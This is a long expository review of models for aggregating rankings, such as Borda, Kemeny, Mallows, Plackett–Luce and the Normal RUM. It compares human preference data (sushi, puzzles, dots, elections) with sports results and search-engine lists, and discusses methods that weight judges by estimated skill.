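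The random walk compares two pages using only the engines that ranked both, whereas Borda must score even the pages that an engine never listed. Dwork and colleagues note that every way of assigning such scores gives bad results in some cases. They measured agreement with the engines, not usefulness to a reader, but Volkovs and Zemel also found Borda weakest when they scored merged lists against the annotators' labels. On their larger collection, Borda's top result scored 19 out of 100 on a standard measure of relevance, against 40 for Bradley–Terry. Borda's poor results are probably due to the missing entries rather than to the lists coming from machines. Borda would be just as risky for a panel of people who had each seen a handful of films from a long catalogue, and it is much safer for the sushi survey.

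### Cases near the boundary

A useful test for borderline cases is whether the order would exist if nobody had formed an opinion about the items. In gymnastics and diving it would not, because the result is a panel's verdict on what the athletes did. Until 2004, figure skating used rank aggregation. Officials converted each judge's marks into a ranking of the skaters and then combined the rankings. A single sport can also involve both judgments and physical outcomes. In boxing, a knockout is a physical outcome, while a points decision is the combined opinion of three judges. Ski jumping results add judges' style marks to points for measured distance.

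Judged sports belong with human rankings because judges decide the results. Pooling all boxing results mixes knockouts with judges' decisions, and only the latter can involve a judge's mistake.

Fans' predictions of a final league table are unusual among human rankings because a true order exists, though it is known only at the end of the season. The predictions can also mix perceptual error with preference, since a fan may place a favorite team too high. Yi, Li and Liu (2016), in *Bayesian Aggregation of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers*, analyzed a similar case, in which 13 experts ranked 24 American football quarterbacks before a week's games in 2014. Eleven put Andrew Luck first, but the group disagreed much more about Mark Sanchez, ranking him anywhere from 9th to 22nd.

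Yi and colleagues note that the experts may have consulted the same published statistics, such as pass completion rates and yards per attempt. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 13 independent judges would be. The quarterbacks' later performances are match results, but the forecasts are human judgments and have the weaknesses of human judgment, including correlated error.

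A model of betting combines human judgments with race results. Ali estimated each horse's parameters from its share of the money bet to win, used them to predict which horses would finish second and third, and compared the predictions with the actual results. Because the estimates come from bettors' opinions, a poor prediction could result from errors in either those opinions or the formula.

In a second data set from Yi and colleagues, the judges define the right answer. A group of 69 orthodontists in 2009 ranked the treatment results of 108 patients, working through nine groups of 12. One patient's position ranged from 2nd to 12th across just 15 of the orthodontists. The field treats the average view of experienced practitioners as the standard for a good outcome, so a single orthodontist can depart from the standard, but there is no separate true order against which to check the whole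 panel.

Search rankings learned from human behavior are the hardest case. Dwork and colleagues observed in 2001 that companies already used human evaluators to train their search engines, and that the engines would carry the evaluators' biases. Engines also learn from clicks and from the time people spend on a page. Volkovs and Zemel describe these as indirect evidence that correlates closely with preference when pooled across many users. But people tend to click on results near the top, so a click doesn't reliably show which of two pages someone prefers.

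Clicks are human data, since each one records a person's choice. The list returned by an engine trained on them is better treated as the output of an algorithm, because no person put those pages in that order. Even if a million people contributed clicks, the engine supplies one list per query, and counting that list as the rankings of a million judges would greatly overstate the evidence. Two engines trained on the same people's clicks may also make the same mistakes.

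### Cycles in sport

Physical contests can produce inconsistent results, as human judgments can. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists documented cycles in dominance contests between animals, in competitive games and in human judgments.

Sport produces cycles because competitors react to one another. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three players of rock–paper–scissors who always make the same move. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. If all pairs play equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives the three players equal strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game, although every result is certain.

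An uneven schedule makes the problem worse. Suppose Rock and Scissors play 20 games while the other two pairs play 10 each. Rock then has 20 wins and the others have 10 each, and the fitted strengths are about 1.52 for Rock, 1.00 for Paper and 0.66 for Scissors. The model ranks Rock first and predicts that it will beat Paper 60% of the time, although Rock loses all of those games. Doubling the number of games for every pair would not change the estimates. In Okahara and colleagues' terms, the model converges on the best transitive approximation to intransitive data.

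Spearing and colleagues fixed this by adding a term for each pair to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_k + θ_ik))

Here r is a team's skill and θ_ik is the advantage that team i has over team k beyond what their skills predict. Estimating a separate θ for every pair would fit noise, so the method sorts the pairs into a small number of groups that share a value. The researchers chose American League baseball because it is highly strategic and the teams meet often. The extended model predicted new games better than Bradley–Terry did in each of the nine seasons they studied.

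Intransitivity varies a great deal between sports. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry with a more flexible model on professional tennis and StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command armies of different units. The flexible model correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out StarCraft II results, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly ahead, at 65.8% to 65.2%. The paper suggests that tennis offers fewer ways to change strategy, and that professionals need to be good all-rounders because opponents quickly exploit any weakness.

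According to the same analysis, 70% of StarCraft II triplets violate strong stochastic transitivity. This count includes violations of any size, and most of them need not be cycles. A triplet fails if, for instance, one player does slightly better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker. If win probabilities were picked at random, regardless of skill, 75% of triplets would fail. Yet skill clearly matters in StarCraft II, since a model with a single score per player predicts 71% of the results correctly. The 70% figure also includes estimation error, because it is based on estimated probabilities. The improvement in predicting new games is therefore better evidence of intransitivity than the share of triplets that fail.

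Baseball and StarCraft II results also have these patterns, so finding one in human rankings doesn't make the data distinctively human. But the cause is different. Rock beats Scissors because of something about those two players. Pictures of dots don't interact, so a cycle among them has to come from the people comparing them.

### The same models fitted to people, races and search engines

The fairest way to compare the three kinds of data is to fit the same models to all of them. In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) fitted models to the sushi survey, three Irish elections, the NASCAR races and a large collection of search lists. They compared Plackett–Luce with a model in which an item's chance of being chosen next depends on which other items are still available. The table gives the models' average negative log-likelihood on rankings that were not used to fit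 them. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Data | Who or what made the order | Plackett–Luce | Context-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi survey | People | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | People | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Dublin West election | People | 6.36 | 5.86 |
| Meath election | People | 8.46 | 7.56 |
| NASCAR 2002 | Races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
| Search lists | Algorithms | 12.2 | 9.8 |

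The context-dependent model did better on every row, so Plackett–Luce's shortcomings are not confined to human data. Longer lists have larger total gains, so the gains are comparable only per position. For sushi, a gain of 0.77 over nine choices means the better model gave each choice about 9% more probability on average. For NASCAR, with around 35 finishers per list, the increase is about 35%. On this evidence, Plackett–Luce misses more structure in NASCAR results than in sushi preferences.

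The same gain can have different causes, though. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many Irish voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop, so seeing the first name helps to predict the second. Races have no equivalent, but the NASCAR lists leave out drivers who didn't enter or didn't finish, so part of the gain there may come from predicting who takes part rather than who is faster. The search result is less certain than the others because both of its figures have standard errors of about 1.

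The Mallows model did worst on all these data sets, but these scores are weak evidence about the model itself. It scored 22.23 on the sushi survey, worse than the 15.10 that comes from treating all 3.6 million possible orders as equally likely. A Mallows model can always match 15.10 by setting its noise to the maximum, so the problem must be in how the researchers fitted or scored it. They used a quick approximation to find the reference ranking.

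One pattern does separate human judgments from race results and search lists. *Choosing to Rank* includes a second context-dependent model, which represents each choice as a random walk among the remaining items. It did better than the first on NASCAR races and search lists, but worse on sushi preferences and all three elections. This may reflect the amount of data. The second model has more parameters, which *Choosing to Rank* suggests may have helped it with 74 drivers and only 35 races, while the sushi survey has thousands of lists and the elections have tens of thousands. The second model also did better on a group of smaller sets of complete rankings from a public library of preference data.

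Volkovs and Zemel provide a second comparison, between search lists and film ratings. On search lists, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce performed about equally well. On the MovieLens film ratings, the top film under Plackett–Luce scored about 70 out of 100 for agreement with users' ratings, and the top film under Bradley–Terry scored 40 or less. This gap could come from how the researchers prepared the ratings rather than from a difference between people and machines. Plackett–Luce used each person's films in order, while Bradley–Terry used the size of the differences between ratings. The researchers also had to fill in missing ratings with predictions before they could score the results.

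### Differences of kind and of degree

Mao and colleagues, in their work on variation in human judgment, wrote that human rankings "may be substantially different from traditional statistical ranking data", by which they meant data such as sports results and search engine results. The word "may" is appropriate because their three data sets (sushi, sliding puzzles and pictures of dots) all came from people. They showed that the Normal RUM describes those data better than the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models do, but this can't establish that human data are different without sports or search data for comparison.

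Their mathematical argument doesn't establish it either. They point out that Plackett–Luce, which assumes equal noise for every item, can't represent an item like sea urchin, which some people love and others hate. But they also say this limitation applies to any data set. A racing driver who either wins or crashes would cause the same problem.

Several supposed peculiarities of human rankings are therefore differences of degree. Missing items, cycles and drift also occur in sport or search, sometimes more strongly than in a typical survey. In meta-search, engines can differ in reliability, as judges do. Volkovs and Zemel gave each engine a parameter between 0 and 1 for how closely it follows the consensus, and this version of their model performed best.

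Human rankings differ in kind from match results and search lists in three ways. First, human judges can disagree because they misperceive something or because they have different preferences. An upset in a football match is neither perceptual error nor a difference in preference, and a search engine that returns an odd list is still following its program. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to average out disagreement or respect it only when the rankings come from people.

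The second difference is that a person's ranking can change with the question, the order of presentation or a conversation with another judge, even when the items stay the same. The finishing order of a race doesn't depend on how a question is worded. The third difference is that competitors adapt to their opponents, unlike items such as sushi that people rank by preference.

It is not yet known whether noise varies more from item to item in human data than in other data. Seshadri and colleagues left the Normal RUM out of their comparison, and Mao and colleagues did not include any races. A direct test would be to fit the Normal RUM to both the sushi survey and the NASCAR results and compare how much the estimated spreads vary across items.

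## Tests of the standard models on sushi, puzzle and dot rankings

The most direct tests of the standard models on human rankings come from two papers by Andrew Mao and overlapping groups of co-authors. *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* measured which aggregation methods came closest to a known true order. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* measured which probability model best reproduced the judges' disagreements. Both papers use the same puzzle and dot rankings, and the second adds the sushi survey.

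### The three data sets

In the sushi survey that Toshihiro Kamishima published in 2003, 5,000 Japanese adults each ranked the same ten types. Three contain tuna (plain tuna, fatty tuna and tuna roll), five contain other seafood (shrimp, squid, sea eel, sea urchin and salmon roe), and the other two are egg and cucumber roll. The respondents could also rate sushi on a five-point scale, but most gave only a few ratings, according to *Modeling Preferences* (2023). Sushi has no true order, so the rankings vary because people's preferences differ.

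The puzzle and dot rankings come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. An 8-puzzle is a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Each worker ranked four scrambled boards by the number of moves needed to solve them, from fewest to most. A search algorithm had found the minimum number of moves for each board, so the true order was known. In the dot task, workers ranked four pictures, each with too many dots to count, from fewest dots to most.

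| Difficulty | Puzzles: moves from the solution | Pictures: number of dots |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5, 8, 11, 14 | 200, 209, 218, 227 |
| Second | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 200, 207, 214, 221 |
| Third | 9, 12, 15, 18 | 200, 205, 210, 215 |
| Hardest | 11, 14, 17, 20 | 200, 203, 206, 209 |

Neighbouring puzzles always differ by three moves, and the researchers made the task harder by moving all four boards further from the solution. They made the dot task harder by reducing the difference in the number of dots between pictures. For each task, they made 40 sets of four items at each of four difficulty levels and collected about 20 rankings of each set, or roughly 800 per level. The totals in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, are 3,180 rankings in *Mechanical Turk Puzzle (00025)* (2014) and 3,183 in *Mechanical Turk Dots (00024)* (2014).

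Workers earned ten cents per ranking after passing a short quiz on the instructions. They dragged the items into a line from random positions in a square, so a lazy worker could not accept the order on the screen. Nobody could do more than five rankings in a day or see the same set twice, so the rankings of any one set come from different people. About 1,300 people supplied the 6,400 rankings, or roughly five each, and different sets therefore share some judges.

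The researchers chose the two tasks for their contrast. Extra effort helps on the puzzles, and the workers' comments showed how much it varied. Most compared the boards in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, some built a physical puzzle and moved the pieces, and a few wrote a program to find the exact answer. Workers can do little with the dots except look at them, and they often commented that they couldn't think of a better method.

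### Voting rules with simulated and real judges

The voting study compared plurality, Borda, maximin, Kemeny and a fifth method based on Thurstone's model with equal dispersions. The fifth method splits every ranking into pairs, estimates a value for each item from the pairwise results, and ranks the items by those values. The study measured error in two ways. The first was the number of first-place mistakes, in which a method put the wrong item on top. Ties counted as fractions, so if the best item tied with one other for first place, that was half a mistake. The second was the Kendall tau distance from the true order, which for four items runs from 0 to 6 and averages 3 for a random order.

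The first tests used simulated judges in groups of ten, each ranking four items. Some groups followed the Mallows model, with p between 0.55 and 0.67. In these groups, Borda did best when the noise was high and Kemeny did best when it was lower. Other groups followed Thurstone's model with evenly spaced items, and there Borda was almost always the best of the simple rules. Under both models, plurality was the worst method for finding the best item. Borda only adds up points, yet it did almost exactly as well as the Thurstone method on rankings generated by Thurstone's model. Plurality and maximin were both poor at recovering the whole order.

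The Mallows model reproduces plurality's trouble with ordering all the items. At p = 0.6, a judge ranks each of the four items first with probabilities 0.415, 0.277, 0.185 and 0.123, respectively. Ten judges will on average give the third item 1.8 first places and the fourth 1.2. Plurality orders those two using an expected difference of only about 0.6 votes, while Borda uses the positions that all ten judges gave them.

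For the real judges, the researchers repeatedly drew ten of the roughly twenty rankings in each set and applied every method to the same ten. They averaged each method's mistakes within each set, then used paired t-tests to compare the methods across the 40 sets at each level.

| Aim | Simulated judges | Real judges |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best item | Plurality worst, Borda usually best | Borda among the worst, plurality never worst |
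| Recover the whole order | Plurality and maximin poor | Plurality and maximin poor, no clear winner among the other three |

All the methods did much better than guessing. Depending on the task and difficulty level, they picked the wrong item as best in 10% to 50% of groups, compared with 75% for a random choice. On average, they put between 0.6 and 1.8 of the six pairs in the wrong order. Errors rose with difficulty in both tasks, as the researchers had intended.

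The evidence is stronger for whole orders than for finding the best item. For whole orders, almost all the differences between the two poor rules and the other three were significant at the 0.01 level, and they were as expected from the simulations. For finding the best item, Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes, but the differences reached the 0.01 level only at several points. An earlier version of the study, *Social Choice for Human Computation* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2012), covered only the puzzles and listed the significance of every comparison. The p-values for plurality against Borda at the four levels were 0.10, 0.93, 0.58 and 0.72, so there was no reliable difference between them on the puzzles. The safest conclusion is that plurality no longer had the disadvantage it had in simulation. It is less clear whether plurality is better than Borda at finding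 the best item.

In the 2012 version, Kemeny made significantly fewer first-place mistakes than every other rule at all four levels, with p-values below 0.003. It also beat a points system that the researchers had tuned using the correct answers. The 2013 paper replaced this analysis because the Kemeny program had handled ties wrongly. After the correction, Kemeny no longer had a clear lead.

A tie-breaking error can matter this much because ten judges, being an even number, can split 5–5 on a pair. If each judge orders the pair correctly 60% of the time, this happens in about 20% of groups. When the two items are next to each other in a Kemeny ranking, swapping them leaves the total distance unchanged, so two rankings tie. A program that tries all 24 orders, starting with the correct one, and keeps the first minimum it finds would break every such tie in Kemeny's favor. The 2013 paper doesn't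 describe the exact error, but it averages the mistakes over tied rankings, which removes any such advantage.

### Why the simulations misjudged plurality

Mao and colleagues concluded that the best-known noise models don't reliably predict how voting rules perform on human data. For the puzzles, they attributed this to the simulations drawing all ten judges from the same distribution, when a human group can include both people who glance at the boards and people who write a solver. They were more surprised that the simulations also failed to predict which rules would do well on the dots. They had chosen that task because effort makes little difference to it, so its workers should have resembled the identical judges of the simulation.

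A simple departure from the Mallows model would be enough to make plurality perform well. Suppose that 22% of judges recognize the best of four items and rank it first, while the other judges order the items at random. The best item then comes first as often as it does with Mallows judges at p = 0.6, but it comes second, third and fourth at different rates.

| Position of the best item | Mallows, p = 0.6 | 22% know, 78% guess |
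|---|---|---|
| First | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Second | 0.277 | 0.195 |
| Third | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| Last | 0.123 | 0.195 |

Mallows judges rank the best item second more than twice as often as they rank it last, so Borda gains by giving points for second place. When judges either know or guess, an item in second place is no more likely to be the best than an item in last place, so the points Borda gives it add only noise. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that plurality picks the most likely winner under this error pattern.

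Some puzzle workers probably did guess, since the 2012 paper describes some responses as close to spam. In *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) found that giving more weight to workers who agree with the others improved almost every voting rule on the puzzle rankings, as one would expect if skill varied. But the same weighting gained almost nothing in a two-picture version of the dot task. That fits the original assumption that dot workers are much alike, but leaves the dot result without a good explanation.

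Another response to the failure of the noise models is to assume no noise model at all. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, treat the judges' errors as if an adversary had chosen them, and derive worst-case limits on the error of the combined ranking from the average accuracy of the individual rankings. Their approach adds a setting for how much adversarial error to guard against, and Meir and colleagues found no obvious way to choose it when they tried the rule on ranking data.

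The voting study recommends using Borda when the whole order matters and considering plurality when only the top item does, since plurality needs a single choice from each judge. This advice is based on groups of ten judges ranking four items, in tasks where the judges as a group knew something. On harder questions, the judges may know too little for any of these rules to help. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked 720 Mechanical Turk workers to rank four countries by population, four films by box-office takings or four paintings by auction price. Individual workers chose the wrong item for first place about 75% of the time, no better than chance.

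### Why pairwise rates rise steadily in the older models

In the modelling study, Mao and colleagues examined the probability models directly, without voting rules. They fitted the Mallows, Plackett–Luce and Normal RUM models to each data set by maximum likelihood, then compared the models' pairwise rates with those in the data. A pairwise rate is the share of judges who rank one particular item above another, so ten types of sushi give 45 rates, one for each pair.

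The Mallows and Plackett–Luce models both restrict the rates at which one item ranks above another. In Plackett–Luce, the chance that A ranks above B depends only on the difference between their scores, u_A − u_B, and increases with it. If B ranks higher overall than C, it has the higher score, so u_B − u_X is larger than u_C − u_X for any third item X, and B must rank above X more often than C does. The same argument applies to Thurstone's model with equal dispersions, and to any other model that gives each item a single score and in which the chance increases with the difference between scores.

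For the Mallows model, take the reference ranking A > B > C. The judges who put A above C but below B are those who submit B > A > C. The judges who put A above B but below C are those who submit C > A > B. Everyone else counts towards both rates or neither, so

P(A > C) − P(A > B) = P(B > A > C) − P(C > A > B)

The ranking B > A > C has one disagreement with the reference ranking, and C > A > B has two. Each disagreement multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, which is less than 1, so the right-hand side is positive. At p = 0.7 it is 0.186 − 0.080 = 0.106, which is the rise from 0.700 for neighbours to 0.806 for items two places apart.

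The same argument works in a list of any length. Suppose B and C are neighbours in the reference ranking, with A somewhere above them. If a judge ranks C above A and A above B (C > A > B), exchanging B and C while leaving everything else in place removes exactly one disagreement with the reference ranking. The exchange puts B and C in the right order. Because they are neighbours in the reference ranking, any item between them in the judge's ranking belongs either above both or below both, so it is in the wrong order with exactly one of them before the exchange and exactly one afterwards. Rankings with B > A > C are therefore together 1/φ times as probable as those with C > A > B, so A is more likely to be above C than above B.

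The Mallows model also requires equal rates for all pairs that are the same number of places apart. Under the Normal RUM fitted to the sushi data, an estimated 69% of people rank fatty tuna above tuna, and 55% rank tuna above shrimp, the next item down. A Mallows model gives both pairs the same rate, so at least one will be wrong. Mao and colleagues found that the fitted Mallows model systematically overestimated some rates and underestimated others, and that Plackett–Luce did better but still deviated noticeably. With 5,000 judges, the standard error of a pairwise rate is at most 0.7 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain misfits much larger than that.

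### A separate variance for each item

The Normal RUM removes these restrictions by giving every item its own standard deviation σ in addition to its mean μ. The chance that A ranks above B then depends on (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The item with the higher mean still wins more than half of the comparisons, but a larger σ for either item increases the denominator and moves the chance towards 0.5.

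Suppose a restaurant sells four dishes. A is popular, with a mean of 2, and D is unpopular, with a mean of −2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. B, which nearly everyone finds acceptable, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. C has a mean of 0. The table shows how C does against the others if people agree about it (σ = 0.5) and if they don't (σ = 3).

| Chance that C ranks above | σ_C = 0.5 | σ_C = 3 |
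|---|---|---|
| A (mean 2) | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| B (mean 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| D (mean −2) | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The means are unchanged, but C now beats the popular dish about seven times as often and loses to the unpopular one about seven times as often. Win rates also no longer rise steadily with average rank. B ranks above C on average and beats it 57% of the time, but B beats A only 9% of the time, while C beats A 26% of the time.

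Plackett–Luce can't represent the divisive version of C. In the Normal RUM, A beats D 99.8% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 6.1 in Plackett–Luce. C loses to A as often as it beats D, so its score has to be halfway between theirs, which gives it a 95% chance of beating D instead of 74%. Shrinking the gap between A and D to 2.05 corrects C's rates, but then A beats D only 89% of the time. A maximum likelihood fit will get all three rates somewhat wrong.

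The variance can also affect decisions. B has a higher mean than C and beats it in a direct comparison, so any consensus ranking based on means puts B ahead. But C would be the favorite of about 26% of customers, and B of about 6%. A caterer who has to serve everyone the same meal should prefer B, whereas a restaurant adding a dish to a long menu might do better with C.

### Uneven uncertainty in the three data sets

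On the sushi survey, the Normal RUM matched the observed pairwise rates far more closely than either older model. Sea urchin, which divides people, had the largest variance of the ten types, and tuna roll, which gets steady but moderate support, had the smallest. A single consensus ranking would hide this difference because it gives each type only a position.

The fitted model also separated the types more clearly at the two ends of the ranking than in the middle. Fatty tuna, the most popular type, and cucumber roll, the least popular, are well separated from the types next to them, but in many neighbouring pairs between them, the estimated share of people who prefer one type to the other is close to 50%. The number of judges needed therefore varies greatly from pair to pair, and a survey large enough to identify the favourite can be far too small to order the types below it. For a majority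 of judges to have a 95% chance of matching the population's preference, about 16 judges are needed when 69% of people prefer one type, and about 230 when 55.4% do, which is the estimate for tuna over shrimp.

In the puzzle task, uncertainty increased further down the ranking. At all four difficulty levels, workers found it easier to compare the two boards closest to the solution than the two furthest away. A board 7 moves from the solution is easy to tell from one 10 moves away, but boards 13 and 16 moves away look much the same. Both pairs differ by three moves, but that is 43% of the smaller number in the first pair and 23% in the second.

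The dot pictures did not show this slope at the easier levels, which the same reasoning explains. With 200, 209, 218 and 227 dots, each picture has 4.1% to 4.5% more than the one before, so the pairs should be about equally hard. At the hardest level, where neighbours differ by only 3 dots, accuracy dropped markedly for the pictures in the middle of the order. Proportions can't explain that drop, because each picture still has about 1.5% more dots than the one before. Mao and colleagues describe the pattern as greater certainty about the extremes, as with sushi, but offer no mechanism.

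In the puzzles, the gaps between items vary. Plackett–Luce can represent this by placing the early boards far apart and the later ones close together, so the puzzle slope is evidence against only the Mallows model. In the sushi data, the variance also differs from item to item, which Plackett–Luce cannot represent. Mao and colleagues report that the estimated variances were more uniform for puzzles and dots than for sushi, so the case for a separate variance per item depends mainly on the sushi survey. Errors of perception may well be about equally large for all the items in a task, even when opinions about food vary more for some items than for others.

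### How much the close fit proves

Mao and colleagues tested the models on the same rankings they had used to fit them, which favors the model with the most parameters. They answered this objection by pointing out that the Normal RUM has only 20 parameters for 5,000 sushi rankings. Two of the 20 only set the origin and unit of the scale, which leaves 18 free parameters to match 45 pairwise rates, so a close match is informative. But four puzzles or pictures have only six pairwise rates, and the Normal RUM has six free parameters for them (four means and four standard deviations, minus two), while Plackett–Luce has three. The Normal RUM's closer fit on those two tasks is therefore almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how people judge puzzles or dots.

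Tests on new data are more convincing. The 2012 paper that introduced the fitting method, *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, compared normal models with Plackett–Luce on the sushi survey and on an election. In both, the normal models predicted held-out rankings better, with 95% confidence, as long as the sample was not too small. They also did better on the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts a small penalty for each parameter. The paper does not report the same confidence for the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty is heavier for all but the smallest samples. A later comparison on the sushi data, *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022), did not test the normal models, but found that Plackett–Luce predicted new rankings less well than those used to fit it. Dividing the judges into several groups, each with its own set of scores, improved Plackett–Luce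 only a little.

Variances are also harder to interpret for the puzzles and dots than for sushi, because each estimate comes from about 800 rankings pooled across 40 sets. "The board at 13 moves" is 40 different boards, some of which probably look nearly solved and others far from solved. The fitted variance combines workers' errors with real differences between those boards. A researcher could separate the two using the individual files for the 160 sets, although 20 rankings per set is not many for estimating variances.

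Pairwise rates also leave out part of the information in a ranking. Suppose half the judges submit A > B > C and the other half C > B > A. Every pairwise rate is 50%, the same as if all the judges had ranked at random, even though these judges hold two firm opinions. Sea urchin's large variance could hide a similar split. A food that people either love or hate would have a distribution with two humps, whereas a normal distribution has most people near the middle. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) notes that Kamishima attributed much of the variation in Japanese taste to region, and *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) describes the same survey with six groups of people, each with its own consensus ranking. Whether one wide distribution or several narrower ones better describes sea urchin can't be determined from pairwise rates.

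The example with rankings A > B > C and C > B > A also breaks the assumption that each item's noise is independent. B is always in the middle because everyone who likes A dislikes C. A Normal RUM with equal means can't put B in the middle more than half the time, whatever its variances, because it draws the values of A and C independently. In the sushi survey, the values of fatty tuna, tuna and tuna roll may well rise and fall together.

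The modelling study also assumes that the other items on the list have only a slight effect on how people order a given pair. The data can't test this, because all 5,000 people ranked the same ten types of sushi, and the puzzles and dots always came in fours with fixed spacing, so no pair ever appeared alongside different items. An experiment could test it by showing the same two items to different judges within different lists.

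## Judges of unequal skill and majorities that are wrong

Workers in the puzzle experiment varied widely in effort, but the Borda count gives all their rankings the same weight. Researchers who knew each judge's skill could do better. Suppose seven judges compare A with B. One is right about such pairs 92% of the time and picks A. The other six are each right 59% of the time and all pick B. The first judge's answer is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 times as probable if A is above B, and the other six answers together are (0.59/0.41)^6 = 8.9 times as probable if B is above A. A is therefore the slightly better guess, even though six of the seven judges picked B.

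Researchers rarely know these percentages. They can test judges on questions with known answers, but sometimes no such questions exist, as when judges predict the final table of a season that has just begun. Several methods therefore estimate skill from the rankings alone, by measuring how closely each judge agrees with the others.

### Informed judges and guessers

The simplest version sorts judges into two types. *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information* (Steyvers, Lee and colleagues, 2009) extends the Mallows model by assuming that each judge is either informed or guessing, with a prior probability of one half for each. An informed judge's ranking follows the Mallows model, while a guesser is equally likely to submit any order.

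Suppose five judges rank four items, and an informed judge orders each pair correctly with probability p = 0.8.

| Judge | Ranking | Distance from A > B > C > D | Chance of being informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D | 0 | 92% |
| 2 | A > B > C > D | 0 | 92% |
| 3 | B > D > A > C | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | C > B > A > D | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | D > C > B > A | 6 | 0.3% |

The Kemeny ranking for these five judges is B > A > C > D, with a total distance of 11, compared with 12 for A > B > C > D. If all five judges were informed, the Kemeny ranking would be four times as likely as A > B > C > D. When the model allows for guessing, A > B > C > D is about five times as likely as the Kemeny ranking. Two guessers would submit the same order only once in 24 times, so the match between judges 1 and 2 is evidence that both are informed. The other three look like guessers, so their agreement in putting B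 above A is weak evidence. The last column of the table gives each judge's chance of being informed if A > B > C > D is the true order.

Steyvers and colleagues used answers from 78 students at the University of California, Irvine, to test this model and a Thurstone model with the same allowance for guessing. Each student answered 17 general-knowledge questions by ordering ten items, such as rivers by length or the Ten Commandments by their place in the list. In a random order, an average of 22.5 of the 45 pairs of items are the wrong way round.

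| Source of the ranking | Average number of wrong pairs |
|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 9.67 |
| Best student over all 17 questions | 7.8 |
| Borda | 7.47 |
| Mallows with guessers | 7.29 |
| Thurstone with guessers | 7.29 |

The sorting into types looks plausible. The Thurstone version classed 32% of the students as guessers on the Ten Commandments and 16% on the US presidents. On the Ten Commandments, the students' distances from the group's answer had a separate peak at about 22, where random orders would fall.

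However, identifying the guessers reduced the error by only 0.18 pairs per question compared with Borda. A guesser gives every item the same number of Borda points on average, so guessers add noise without favoring any order. In a group of 78, most of that noise cancels out. Identifying the guessers should help more in a panel of five or ten.

### A separate spread for each judge

Skill usually comes in more than two grades. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, used a Thurstone model in which all judges share the same item means μ, but judge j has a personal standard deviation σ_j. The Normal RUM has one spread per item, whereas this model has one per judge:

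P(judge j ranks A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_j√2))

| Judge's spread | Accuracy when the means are 1 apart | Accuracy when the means are 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

A computer estimates the item means and the judges' spreads together. When students ordered ten films by release date, a sizeable group gave similar orders while the others were scattered. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, so such close agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is likely if the item means follow the group's order and the group's members have small spreads. The computer assigns large spreads to the scattered judges, because a judge with a small spread would almost never submit an order so far from the means.

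The spreads then determine how much each judge influences the means. Suppose a judge has ranked A above B, and the program tests moving the mean of A from 1 above B's to 1 below it. For a judge with a spread of 0.5, the probability of the observed answer would drop from 0.92 to 0.08. For a judge with a spread of 3, it would drop only from 0.59 to 0.41. The estimated means therefore depend more on the judges with small spreads, and the program doesn't need the correct answer to compute them.

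Lee and colleagues applied the model to 23 data sets. In the largest task, 26 students sorted cards naming the first 44 US presidents into chronological order. Eighteen other tasks tested general knowledge, nearly all with ten items. The last four asked for predictions about the 32 teams of the National Football League, the teams in each of the two National Basketball Association conferences, and the 21 contestants on a season of the television show *Survivor*. They then compared each judge's estimated spread with that judge's actual distance from the true order.

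| Tasks | Correlation between estimated spread and actual error |
|---|---|
| 44 US presidents | 0.95 |
| 18 other knowledge tasks | Many above 0.90, lowest 0.47 (hardness of materials) |
| Football and basketball predictions | About 0.85 in each of the three |
| *Survivor* prediction | 0.48 |

These correlations are impressive for a method that has no answer key, but they depend heavily on the consensus being right. *Leveraging Diversity to Improve the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that the model's order of the presidents had 37 of the 946 pairs wrong. A judge's distance from the consensus can therefore differ from their distance from the truth by at most 37, so anything that tracks distance from the consensus will also track distance from the truth. The correlation should fall when the group knows less. The hardness question fits this, since the Thurstone model in the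 2009 study had 14 of the question's 45 pairs wrong.

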